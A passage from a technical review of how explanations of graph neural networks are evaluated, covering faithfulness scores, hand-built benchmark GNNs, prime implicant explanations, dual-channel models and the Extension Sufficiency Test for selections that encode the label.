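Here f gives the class probabilities and d is a distance between two sets of them. The formulas exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec) turn the averages into scores where higher is better, and the overall faithfulness is their harmonic mean. If the output changes by 0.2 on average in both tests, the scores are 0.82 for sufficiency and 0.18 for necessity, and the overall faithfulness is 0.30.

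Fid and RFid are special cases with particular choices of d and G′. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, an explanation can look perfectly faithful under one set of changes and entirely unfaithful under another.

They also measured the sufficiency of three models' explanations on a synthetic motif dataset, using two versions of the test. One both replaced the part of the graph outside the explanation with part of another graph and deleted random edges. The other only deleted edges outside the explanation.

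| Model | Familiar graphs, swap and delete | Familiar graphs, delete only | Unfamiliar graphs, swap and delete | Unfamiliar graphs, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 | 85 ± 6 | 86 ± 3 |

Every score was lower when the test included swaps, which is unsurprising because a swap can bring in evidence for another label. For example, the part of nitroaniline outside its NO2 group contains an NH2 group, and swapping that part into a harmless molecule could make the molecule mutagenic.

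The ranking of the models also changed: on familiar graphs, LECI came first with swaps and GSAT came first without them. But the gaps between the top models were about as large as the variation between seeds, so the experiment is better evidence that the scores shift than that the rankings do. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a bank that certifies the faithfulness of its explanations should disclose which changes it tested, since it could otherwise pick a test that its explanations pass.

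Another problem is that necessity scores do not penalize irrelevant edges in an explanation, as the nitrobenzene example showed for Fid+. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation, so it removes the relevant edges whatever else the explanation contains. RFid+ deletes each relevant edge with the same probability, however many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

Nec solves this by deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation. With two deletions in the nitrobenzene example, the probability falls by an average of 0.76 if the explanation contains only the nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.51 if it also includes the carbon–nitrogen bond, and 0.17 if it is the whole molecule. Azzolin and colleagues set the number of deletions from the average graph size in the dataset. Setting it from the size of each graph would bias the comparison. If an explanation has two edges and only one is relevant, a 10%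 rule deletes one of them in a 10-edge graph, which removes the relevant edge half the time, but deletes both in a 20-edge graph.

On GSAT's explanations, RFid+ was 18 when the explanation was the top 30% of the graph and 21 when it was the top 90%, whereas Nec fell from 54 to 34. Nec made a fixed number of deletions, equal to 30% of the average graph's size, so it removed roughly all of a small explanation but only a third of a large one.

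A perfect faithfulness score is not always desirable. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an ordinary GNN gives different outputs for different graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. Subgraph-selecting GNNs can have smaller ones if their extractor and classifier meet the strict conditions given earlier.

The scores do seem to matter outside the tests. Across three models and three datasets, a higher combined score for faithfulness and match to the motif went with a smaller drop in the probability of the correct label on unfamiliar graphs (correlation −0.83). Because the score combines the two, it does not show how much of this was due to faithfulness alone.

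### When the model does not use the motif

Comparing an explanation with a ground-truth motif doesn't require altering the graph, so it avoids testing the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on. But the motif is what determines the label in the dataset, and a trained model may rely on something else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) describe this problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the main pitfalls they found.

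Tests that compare an explanation with a known motif can go wrong when a GNN has a default answer. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a GNN built from decision trees, whose rules a reader can follow. When trained on BA-2Motifs, where the task is to tell houses from cycles, it learned to recognize only houses and classified graphs without one as cycles. A faithful explanation of this model would not highlight the cycle, even though the cycle is the official motif for one of the two classes.

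GSAT's AUC of 98.7 on BA-2Motifs suggests that its extractor scores cycle edges highly as well. Its classifier may use those edges, or it may have the same default rule and need only the houses. The AUC would be the same in both cases.

A GNN may also need only part of a motif. In a task where nodes belong either to a tree or to a cycle, DT+GNN recognised cycle nodes by whether their neighbours had exactly two neighbours each. The rest of the cycle did not affect the decision, so an explanation that marked the whole cycle would be more plausible but less faithful.

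Conversely, a method can match the motif without examining the model. If the motif always lies next to the node to be classified, a method that marks that node's nearest neighbours will score well, even if the GNN uses something else.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the danger with their MixMotif dataset, in which the base graph can serve as a shortcut, as in Spurious-Motif. They trained one GNN on unbiased data and another on strongly biased data. A good explainer should have revealed the second GNN's bias, but PGExplainer gave similar explanations for both, and these still closely matched the motif. A test based on the motif would have given PGExplainer a high score even though it failed to reveal the shortcut.

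Faber and colleagues designed three benchmarks to avoid such pitfalls. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes one, called Infection, in which a few nodes in a random graph are infected and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the node in question. However, Tortorella (2025) finds that generated datasets are too easy, and that realistic ones are so few that chance strongly affects comparisons. Harder datasets would distinguish better between explainers, but they would not by themselves show that a trained GNN uses the motif.

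### Benchmarks with known model behaviour

A more direct solution is to write the GNN by hand, so that its important edges follow from its design. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) do this in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, with a GNN that imitates label propagation, in which each node takes the majority label of its neighbours. A node labelled A starts with the list (1, 0), one labelled B with (0, 1), and an unlabelled node with (0, 0). Each layer adds up the neighbours' lists, subtracts each total from the other and replaces negative results with 0.

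Suppose an unlabelled node has three neighbours with label A and one with label B. The sum is (3, 1), which becomes (2, 0), and a final sigmoid gives a probability of 0.88 for A. Deleting one edge to an A neighbour leaves (1, 0) and a probability of 0.73. Deleting two leaves a tie and a probability of 0.50.

In the benchmark, an edge is important if it belongs to a minimal set whose deletion lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less. Here, any two of the three A edges form such a set, so all three are important and the B edge is not. Deleting one edge at a time would not have identified any of them, because no single deletion changes the predicted class. A faithful explainer should rank every important edge above every unimportant one.

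The study tested post-hoc explainers on a two-layer version of this GNN. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. Like AUC, this measures how well the scores rank the edges, but it penalises false positives more heavily when important edges are rare. Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv are citation networks. LRP and Deconvolution are methods that trace the output back through the GNN.

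| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv | OGBN-ArXiv, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.5 | 98.8 | 92.1 | 96.9 |
| Deconvolution | 91.3 | 95.3 | 65.7 | 96.2 |
| LRP | 99.4 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 99.2 |

The explainers did well on the two sparse networks and worse on the larger, denser one. They often mistakenly gave a high score to an edge leading into a neighbour whose own edge to the target was unimportant, although nothing that arrives at such a neighbour can help the prediction. Correcting this by lowering the scores of these edges raised Deconvolution's result on OGBN-ArXiv by 30 points.

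Another error was numerical. In dense graphs, Deconvolution and LRP gave many edges scores so close to zero that the edges could not be ranked reliably. Multiplying the GNN's weights by a constant, which leaves its classifications unchanged, largely fixed the problem.

GNNExplainer's results here show that it can find the edges a GNN uses when the GNN is simple enough. They are far better than its motif AUC of 67.4 on BA-2Motifs in Miao and colleagues' experiments. However, the comparison cannot show how much of that poor score came from GNNs that did not use the whole motif, because the tasks and measures differ, and here GNNExplainer had 10,000 optimisation steps per explanation and a very simple GNN to explain.

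The benchmark covers only node classification and post-hoc explainers, and a hand-written GNN has no trained extractor to test. For GNNs that select subgraphs, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) instead control the explanation by training accurate models to select nodes that carry no evidence for the label. A reliable test of faithfulness should reject these explanations.

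## What a selected subgraph can and cannot say about the rule the model follows

An explanation can pass faithfulness tests on one graph and still leave a user unsure how the model will treat other graphs. A chemist who sees the nitro group of nitrobenzene highlighted may conclude that the model calls every molecule with a nitro group mutagenic. Whether that conclusion is safe depends on the kind of rule the model follows. In the 2025 paper that introduced SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues treat a model as a function from graphs to labels and compare three kinds of explanation by how much they reveal about that function.

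### Trivial, prime implicant and faithful explanations

A trivial explanation is a smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph. If f(G) is the label the model predicts for G, a subgraph R is a trivial explanation when

f(R) = f(G), and no smaller subgraph of G has this label.

The published version of the paper by Azzolin and colleagues uses the name "minimal explanations" instead. These are the selections that minimise the losses of GSAT and SMGNN in the ideal case described earlier. The proof also assumes that the classifier labels every graph correctly, including the fragments, which is a strong assumption for a trained GNN.

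The term "prime implicant" comes from logic. Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*, give the example of the rule "(x and y) or not z". If x and y are true and z is false, the rule holds for two separate reasons: x and y are both true, and z is false. Each reason guarantees the answer whatever the remaining values are, and no part of it would do so alone. The full set of prime implicants is enough to reconstruct a logical formula. For graphs, R is a prime implicant explanation when

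f(R′) = f(G) for every R′ with R ⊆ R′ ⊆ G, and no smaller part of R has this property.

The label must therefore hold for R alone and also when any of the deleted elements return.

A formally faithful explanation is both sufficient and necessary. Azzolin and colleagues use the same scores as in their other 2025 study, but count only changes in the predicted label. The average in each formula is then the share of cases in which the label changes. Because this share cannot exceed 1, necessity is at most 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 and faithfulness at most 0.77.

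If the test can delete any combination of edges, an explanation has perfect sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant explanation of the graph, and nonzero necessity exactly when it overlaps with every such explanation.

### When the subgraph states the rule

Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. In nitrobenzene, the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are the only trivial explanation and the only prime implicant explanation, and they have the maximum faithfulness, 0.77. A reader who sees these bonds learns that they are enough for the label, which is the whole rule.

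In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, each nitro group is both a trivial explanation and a prime implicant explanation, but a larger selection scores higher on faithfulness. In the table, every combination of deletions is assumed to be equally likely.

| Selected bonds | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of one group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus one from the other group | 1 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
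| All four nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| All 12 bonds in the molecule | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The first selection conveys the rule clearly but scores zero because it omits a second cause of the same prediction. The second selection scores much better, although half a nitro group has no meaning under the rule. A faithfulness score measures how completely an explanation covers the causes in one graph, not how clearly it conveys the rule.

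Azzolin and colleagues prove that trivial explanations are also prime implicant explanations for a whole family of rules, those of the form

there exist nodes x₁, …, x_k such that Φ(x₁, …, x_k)

where Φ is a condition on those nodes alone, with no further "for all" or "there exists". Any rule about the presence of a motif has this form. For the nitro group, Φ requires x₁ to be a nitrogen, x₂ and x₃ to be two different oxygens, and x₁ to have a bond to each. Once a subgraph contains three such atoms and their bonds, adding the rest of the molecule cannot remove them, so the label cannot change. This gives some theoretical support to the common practice of using subgraph-selecting GNNs for motif tasks.

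The theorem covers only graphs for which the rule holds. Its proof also uses subgraphs that keep every edge between the selected nodes, which matters if Φ mentions a missing edge. For example, a chain of three nodes satisfies the rule "two nodes have no edge between them". Keeping only the first two nodes, without the edge between them, gives a subgraph that satisfies the rule and is as small as possible. Restoring the edge breaks the rule, so this pair is a trivial explanation but not a prime implicant one. Motif rules that only require edges to be present avoid this problem.

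### When several rules share the same subgraph

Azzolin and colleagues compare two simple rules, "the graph has at least one edge" and "no node is isolated". A graph made of one edge and one unconnected node satisfies only the first. But in every graph that satisfies both, such as a triangle, any single edge is a trivial explanation under either rule, so collecting explanations from thousands of such graphs would not help a user tell which rule the model follows.

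Prime implicant explanations distinguish the rule "at least one edge" from the rule "no node is isolated". In a triangle, a single edge is enough to explain the prediction under the first rule. The second rule requires two edges, because with only one, restoring the third node without its edges would leave that node isolated. The explanation for the second rule must be an edge cover, a set of edges that touches every node.

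Rules about counts have a similar problem. Consider a graph with five red and three blue nodes, and a model that selects nodes. Leaving aside the empty graph, the explanations under three possible rules are:

| Rule | Trivial explanation | Prime implicant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one red node | Any one red node | Any one red node |
| At least as many red as blue nodes | Any one red node | Any three red nodes |
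| At least three red nodes | Any three red nodes | Any three red nodes |

A single red node fits the first two rules. Under the second, three red nodes guarantee the label because the graph has only three blue ones to add. The third rule gives the same selection, so the user would need another graph to tell the second and third rules apart. In a graph with four blue nodes, the second rule would require four red nodes and the third still only three.

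It is harder still for a subgraph to show that a prediction depends on something being absent. Suppose a model classifies benzene as harmless because it has no nitro group. Every part of benzene also lacks a nitro group, so any single carbon is both a trivial and a prime implicant explanation. A model that checks for a missing NH2 group would have the same explanations. In the logical example, an explanation can include "z is false" because it is part of the input, but a subgraph contains only what is present. Testing additions from outside the molecule would not produce a useful subgraph either, since adding a nitro group to any subgraph would change the prediction.

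Even where trivial and prime implicant explanations coincide, they may not identify the rule. Azzolin and colleagues mention that the two coincide for "exactly one red node", a rule outside their family. On a graph with one red node, the explanation is that node, as it would be under "at least one red node". These two rules give different labels only on graphs with several red nodes, and they have the same prime implicant explanations on all other graphs.

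### The cost of richer explanations

Together, the prime implicant explanations of all graphs reveal at least as much about the model's rule as the trivial ones do, because every trivial explanation of one graph is a prime implicant explanation of some graph. Azzolin and colleagues still advise against training extractors to select prime implicant explanations, because they can be very large and are intractable to find.

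The size of an explanation depends on the rule. If the explanation must be an edge cover of a graph with 100 nodes, it has at least 50 edges. With 50 red and 50 blue nodes, the prime implicant explanation for "at least as many red as blue" is all 50 red nodes. Formally faithful explanations can be larger still. For "at least one edge", the only explanation with nonzero necessity is the complete set of edges, since any edge left out would preserve the label. A prediction can also have many explanations. Under the red and blue rule, a graph with 20 red and 10 blue nodes has 184,756 prime implicant explanations, one for each choice of ten red nodes.

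Checking even one candidate subgraph can take a long time. If it has five of a graph's 50 edges, the other 45 can be added back in 2⁴⁵ combinations, and testing them all at a million predictions per second would take more than a year. Testing the candidate alone would be enough if adding edges could never turn a "yes" into a "no", but this isn't guaranteed for a trained GNN.

Weinbauer and colleagues computed prime implicant explanations for a real GNN that predicts whether a chemical reaction is feasible. Its input is a graph that combines the molecules before and after the reaction. They restricted the problem to graphs of at most 25 nodes and to connected subgraphs that contain the bonds the reaction changes. Even so, they found a median of 33 explanations per graph, and 823 for one graph.

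They then compared explanations with the substructures a chemist would expect, for 179 reactions that the GNN had correctly classified as feasible. On a six-point scale, only 3% received one of the two best ratings, while 70% received one of the two worst, meaning that the explanation contained far too many extra atoms or missed part of the expected substructure. One reason may be that the definition is strict. If the GNN wrongly classifies a single intermediate graph as infeasible, every smaller candidate inside that graph is ruled out, and many of these intermediate graphs are unlike anything in the training data. When Weinbauer and colleagues lowered the probability threshold for classifying a graph as feasible from 0.5 to 0.2, the share with good ratings rose to 16% and the share with bad ratings fell to 54%. They also point out that the GNN may not use the same criteria as a chemist,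 in which case a poor match would not show that the explanation is wrong about the GNN.

### Adding a channel for readable rules

Azzolin and colleagues instead propose to leave motifs to the subgraph and state other parts of the rule in another form. Their dual-channel GNN runs two models side by side and combines their outputs:

f(G) = aggr(f₁(G), f₂(G))

f₁ is an ordinary subgraph-selecting GNN such as GSAT or SMGNN, and f₂ is a model simple enough for a person to interpret. In the experiments, f₂ adds up each raw feature over all the nodes, multiplies each total by a learned weight and applies a sigmoid. The two channels first train separately for 20 passes through the data, then together.

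With one feature per colour, the totals are the numbers of red and blue nodes, and f₂ predicts "yes" when

w_red × (number of red nodes) + w_blue × (number of blue nodes) + b ≥ 0

If training gives w_red = −w_blue and b = 0, the model follows the rule "at least as many red nodes as blue". One model trained on the rule "at least two red nodes" had a red weight of 0.89 and b = −1.3, so it predicted "yes" when the number of red nodes exceeded 1.3/0.89 = 1.46, which means two or more.

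The function aggr, a small network, learns how much weight to give each channel. During training, it gradually pushes the channels' outputs towards 0 or 1. Without this step, aggr could use the second channel's exact confidence as well as its yes-or-no answer, and the rule would lose its meaning. On the two-red-nodes task, the average threshold without it was 0.17 instead of 1.23, although the whole model still classified 95% of the graphs correctly.

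The table shows SMGNN's accuracy, in percent, with and without the extra channel, and the effect of switching off one channel of the trained model.

| Rule behind the label | SMGNN | Dual-channel SMGNN | Subgraph channel off | Rule channel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many red as blue nodes | 99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| A cycle and at least two red nodes | 95 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Which of three motifs is present | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

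The model used the suitable channel in each case. The plain models' subgraphs had been uninformative on the colour-counting task. GSAT gave most edges a score near 0.3, the resting value r for that dataset, and the higher-scoring edges showed no pattern. On the second task, SMGNN highlighted the cycle but not the red nodes. With the extra channel, its scores were more concentrated on the cycle.

The readable rule also helped on some unfamiliar graphs. When the graphs in the second task grew from at most 80 nodes to 250, accuracy was 93% for the dual-channel SMGNN and 55% for the plain one. On motifs attached to unfamiliar base graphs, accuracy rose from 65% to 82% on one test set and fell from 62% to 43% on another.

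On five real datasets, the dual-channel models performed about as well as the plain ones. The most revealing dataset was AIDS, a set of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, where the number of atoms almost determines the label. One GSAT model classified every test molecule correctly, probably by counting atoms, but its highlighted subgraphs did not clearly show this. The rule channel at first used too many features to be readable. Azzolin and colleagues then gave every atom an extra feature with the value 1, so that summing this feature over a molecule gives its atom count, and penalised large weights more strongly. In most runs, the channel then relied mainly on this count, with a cut-off of about 12 or 13 atoms.

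### What the second channel leaves unsolved

A readable rule can also vary between seeds. In one of the AIDS runs, the reported cut-off was 22 atoms, but three element counts also had large weights. For molecules made of those three elements, the combined cut-off is between 11 and 14 atoms, similar to the other runs. Different weights can express nearly the same rule because the atom count is the sum of the element counts. With GISST as the subgraph channel, models trained with different seeds also relied on different channels on two of the real datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

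The simple rule channel also covers few of the rules that subgraphs explain poorly. It adds up node features and ignores edges, so it cannot express "no node is isolated", the example that motivated the analysis. It also cannot express "more nitro groups than NH2 groups", which requires counting motifs. A more powerful rule extractor could express such rules, but might be harder to read or check. Geng, Zhao and colleagues, who developed a post-hoc rule extractor called LogicXGNN, warn that existing rule-based methods often measure fidelity on intermediate concepts that users cannot interpret. The rules may then look faithful even if the subgraphs that illustrate them are unreliable.

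The theory describes ideal models, and trained models can fall well short of them. Azzolin and colleagues divided the faithfulness of randomly shuffled explanations by that of the real ones, so lower is better. On the task with a cycle and red nodes, the extra channel lowered SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04. On the three-motif task, where a subgraph should be the ideal explanation, the ratio was 1.00 with or without the channel. SMGNN classified 93% of those graphs correctly, but by this measure its explanations were no more faithful than shuffled ones.

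## When the selection itself encodes the answer

A subgraph-selecting GNN can be accurate even when its explanations contain no evidence for its predictions. The extractor reads the whole graph, so it can predict the label and signal it to the classifier through its choice of elements, even if those elements are uninformative about the label. Such a selection is called a label-encoding explanation. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) prove that common training losses allow such explanations, find them in models trained in the usual way, and propose a test to detect them.

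### A code made of two nodes

The 5,000 graphs in their red-and-blue dataset have up to 100 red and blue nodes with random edges, while the green and violet nodes have no edges. The label is the colour in the majority, and a tie counts as "red". Written out in full, the model from the earlier example works like this:

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | At least as many red as blue nodes | Selects the green node |
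| Extractor | More blue than red nodes | Selects the violet node |
| Classifier | The green node | "Red" |
| Classifier | The violet node | "Blue" |
| Classifier | Anything else | Probability of 0.5 for each label |

In a graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, the extractor selects the green node and the classifier outputs "red". If one red node turns blue, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier outputs "blue". The green and violet nodes are the same in both graphs, so a model that relied on them alone could not tell the graphs apart.

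The explanation is also very stable, because adding or deleting edges never changes the colour counts and so never changes the selection. Azzolin and colleagues use this stability to argue that label encoding is a different problem from the fragility that attacks on explainers exploit.

The green node has no neighbours, so ordinary message passing could not bring it any information about the colour counts. But the GNNs in these experiments also add up the lists of all nodes in every layer and pass the total to each node. Without this total, an extractor could encode the label only in elements within message-passing range of the evidence. That limit is a weak safeguard for small molecules, where two or three layers of message passing cover much of the graph.

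### The same code in words and pixels

Researchers had already described the problem in models that select words from a text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls it degeneration. In a simple case, the extractor selects only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other, so the classifier can read the label from the word's position. The extractor could also select a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. One of the paper's trained models did something similar with a beer review that called the drink cloudy and "pretty gross", selecting a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no". Its extractor received a predicted label as an extra input, which made encoding the label easier.

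Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in images: L2X, which trains an extractor and classifier together, identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. They also proved that if the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under a size penalty selects at most one feature. The classifier can recognise a pixel by its position in the image, but a graph's nodes have no fixed positions, so a GNN needs elements it can recognise by their features or surroundings, like the green and violet nodes.

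### The anchor-set theorem

Azzolin and colleagues define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. They prove that if a dataset has an anchor set and each graph determines its label, a model can reach the lowest possible expected loss by selecting only the anchor node assigned to the correct class. This holds for GSAT, CAL, SMGNN and GMT-lin, and also for LRI, which has the same loss as GSAT. They assume that the extractor can compute the label, that it selects at least one node, and that its selection is hard, meaning that every score is at one of two extremes (0 and 1, or r and 1 in GSAT).

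The proof evaluates each loss term by term. The classifier is always right and fully confident, so the classification loss is 0. In SMGNN, selecting one node out of n adds a size penalty of β/n, and only an empty selection has a smaller penalty. SMGNN's penalty on scores between the extremes is 0 because there are no such scores here. In GSAT, unselected nodes have score r and add nothing, while the selected node adds β ln(1/r), or 0.36β at r = 0.7. CAL's extra terms add nothing because its second classifier can give equal probabilities to all classes for every input.

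A selection that guarantees the label incurs a much larger size penalty. In a graph with 50 red and 40 blue nodes, such a selection needs 40 red nodes. The graph has 92 nodes including the green and violet ones, so SMGNN's size penalty is 40β/92 for this selection and β/92 for the green node alone. At β = 0.4, the value used for this dataset, the penalties are 0.17 and 0.004. A smaller β narrows the difference, but the green node alone has the lower penalty at any positive β.

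An extended version of the theorem does not require the elements to be single nodes that appear in every graph. Each class needs its own list of substructures, with no substructure on two lists, and every graph must contain at least one substructure from its class's list. If these substructures are no larger than the true motif, the size penalty for selecting them is no higher than for selecting the motif. In molecules, a carbon atom could stand for "mutagenic" and a hydrogen atom for "not mutagenic". For a model that selects atoms, the penalty for one carbon would be a third of the penalty for the three atoms of a nitro group.

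The theorem guarantees that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Other solutions can have the same loss, such as selecting a single red node when red wins and a single blue node when blue wins. The theorem does not apply to DIR because DIR always selects a fixed share of the graph.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

To detect these explanations, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation R and deletes parts of the rest of the graph G in many different ways:

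EST(R, G) = maximum of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here f is the whole model and d is a distance between its outputs. In practice, the test draws 50 random graphs, keeping each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then each remaining edge outside it with the same probability. The test rejects the explanation if any draw changes the predicted class or makes the model highly uncertain, for example with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 when there are two classes. Taking the maximum prevents many harmless deletions from hiding one revealing deletion.

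The table shows the results of EST and four older tests on the graph with three red and two blue nodes, for which the model selects the green node.

| Test | Altered graph | Output | Verdict on the green node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | The green node alone | "Red", because 0–0 is a tie | Accepts |
| RFid− | All the nodes, fewer edges | "Red", because the counts are the same | Accepts |
| Suf | The green node with the rest of another "red" graph | "Red" | Accepts |
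| Fid+ | Everything except the green node | 0.5 for each label | Accepts, because removal changed the output |
| EST | For example, one red, two blue, green and violet | "Blue" | Rejects |

Blue outnumbers red in about 19% of EST's draws, so 50 draws are almost certain to include at least one such graph. Fid− would rule out the violet node in a "blue" graph, since the violet node alone does not give "blue", but it does not rule out the green node. Necessity tests such as Fid+ are of little use here because the classifier depends on the green node, so removing it changes the output even though it has nothing to do with the task.

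Someone who controls training can plant such explanations on purpose with little or no loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues did this to get models whose explanations they knew to be unrelated to the task. The table gives the percentage of these explanations that each test rejected (ideally 100), with the range across SMGNN, GSAT and DIR. The digits are MNIST superpixels. The sentiment data are short texts represented as graphs of words, and each graph includes an unconnected comma and full stop.

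| Test | Red and blue | Digits | Mutagenicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST was the only test whose rejection rate was never very low. Suf's rate was slightly higher on mutagenicity, but a test can get a high rate by rejecting almost everything. Azzolin and colleagues therefore also trained models to select all the information the task requires, such as every red node in a "red" graph or the whole digit with its surroundings. EST rejected 1–7% of these explanations, compared with 35–93% for Suf and 7–93% for counterfactual fidelity. Fid− and RFid− also usually accepted them.

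This check covered only the red-and-blue graphs and the digits. On molecules, EST may wrongly reject many explanations because, like the older tests, it produces graphs unlike those in the training data. A bond between two unselected atoms remains only if the random draw keeps both atoms and then the bond, which happens one time in eight, so most of the molec
ules would be left as unfamiliar fragments. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms in order to miss fewer misleading explanations.

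The number of draws also matters. With 60 red and 30 blue nodes, only about one draw in 2,000 leaves blue in the majority, so a test with 50 draws would miss the encoding about 98% of the time. This may be one reason EST rejected only about half of the explanations on the red-and-blue data. With more draws, EST's rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the rates of the other tests either didn't rise or levelled off around 17%.

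If a graph has five red nodes and no blue ones, deleting nodes can never put blue in the majority, so EST accepts the green node however many draws it makes. Recolouring three of the red nodes blue would show that the prediction depends on the red and blue nodes, but EST only deletes. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an exhaustive EST accepts every prime implicant explanation, but they leave open whether such explanations can encode the label. The green node in this graph is a prime implicant explanation that encodes the label.

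*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) includes a similar test, which also samples graphs between the explanation and the full graph and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. If a tester averaged the results, the graph with 60 red and 30 blue nodes would get a nearly perfect score even after thousands of draws, whereas EST would reject the explanation after a single changed prediction.

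### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin and colleagues then trained models with their usual losses, choosing settings that favoured small explanations without lowering accuracy much. The accuracy and rejection figures below are percentages averaged over training runs. The last column describes the selections from one run, except for GSAT on the sentiment data, where it describes all runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Selection |
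|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | One red node for "red", one blue node for "blue" |
| Red and blue | DIR, 1% of nodes | 98.0 | 70.2 | The violet node for "red", one blue node for "blue" |
| Red and blue | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | The green and violet nodes for "red", nothing for "blue" |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background patches |
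| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Single atoms, often carbon or nitrogen |
| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Single atoms, often carbon or hydrogen |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole graph |
| Sentiment | DIR, 10% of nodes | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation for one class, often stop words for the other |
| Sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |

The clearest cases of encoding are DIR and SMGNN on the red-and-blue data. SMGNN's code involved selecting nothing, which the theorem excludes but which is penalized even less than selecting one node. The older tests gave inconsistent results on these models. Fid− rejected none of the explanations in either of the two runs in the table, while EST rejected 47% for DIR and 99% for SMGNN (counting only "red" graphs).

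GSAT's selections on the same data look more reasonable, because red and blue nodes do matter. But nearly every graph contains nodes of both colours, so one red node is no evidence that red is in the majority. The classifier gets the answer from the colour the extractor chose. A user could easily conclude that the model looks for a red node, when it has to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes.

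SMGNN's result on the digits is harder to interpret. Its explanations were clearly poor, with a motif AUC of 43.2, below the 50 expected from random scores. But its node scores were so low that Azzolin and colleagues rescaled them within each graph before selecting the nodes above 0.5. The background patches may have scored only slightly higher than the digit, and the classifier may have received a faint version of the whole image. The rejections indicate that the displayed patches are not enough for the prediction, but they do not establish that the model used them as a code.

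The results on molecules are also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly which rule these models follow. The selected atoms are common in both classes, and SMGNN sometimes selected the same atoms for opposite labels. All three tests reported for these models rejected a large share of the explanations, but strange fragments could cause some of the agreement between the tests.

Two models, GSAT and SMGNN, did well. GSAT selected the digit in the MNIST graphs, with a motif AUC of 82.5, and deleting other parts of the image rarely changed its predictions. On the sentiment data, SMGNN selected words that a reader would also use to judge sentiment. These averages exclude one run in which all of SMGNN's scores fell to 0.

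GSAT got a perfect result on the sentiment data because its scores were all close to 1, so the explanation was the whole graph and EST had nothing to delete. EST cannot detect redundancy, so a rejection rate is informative only alongside the size of the explanations.

### Penalties that are too strong or too weak

Tai and colleagues found that a weak size penalty lets the explanation include edges the prediction does not need. Azzolin and colleagues describe the opposite problem, where strong pressure to select little may make the explanation too small to contain the evidence. Selecting 1% of a red-and-blue graph means selecting about one node, and no single node can show which colour is in the majority. An accurate model with this limit therefore has to encode the answer in its selection.

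Accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem. When Azzolin and colleagues cut DIR's share from 50% to 1% on the red-and-blue data, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 98.0%. Cutting the share from 60% to 10% on the sentiment data lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 82.5%. On the digits, SMGNN's average accuracy fell from 89.9% to 86.8% when they made the size penalty 100 times as strong and also pushed scores harder towards the extremes. Azzolin and colleagues do not report EST's rejection rates for these models under the weaker settings, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

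A moderate setting may not solve the problem, because the explanation size needed can vary from graph to graph. Guaranteeing the label takes 40 red nodes in a graph with 50 red and 40 blue nodes, but only two in a graph with 50 red and two blue nodes. A share large enough for the first graph would include many unnecessary nodes in the second. Designers could still use EST and explanation size together to choose a penalty. A high rejection rate would suggest that the penalty is too strong, and a low rate with very large explanations would suggest that it is too weak.

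### Proposed remedies

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Let L_p be the loss of the main classifier and L_c the loss of the second one. The extractor receives the penalty

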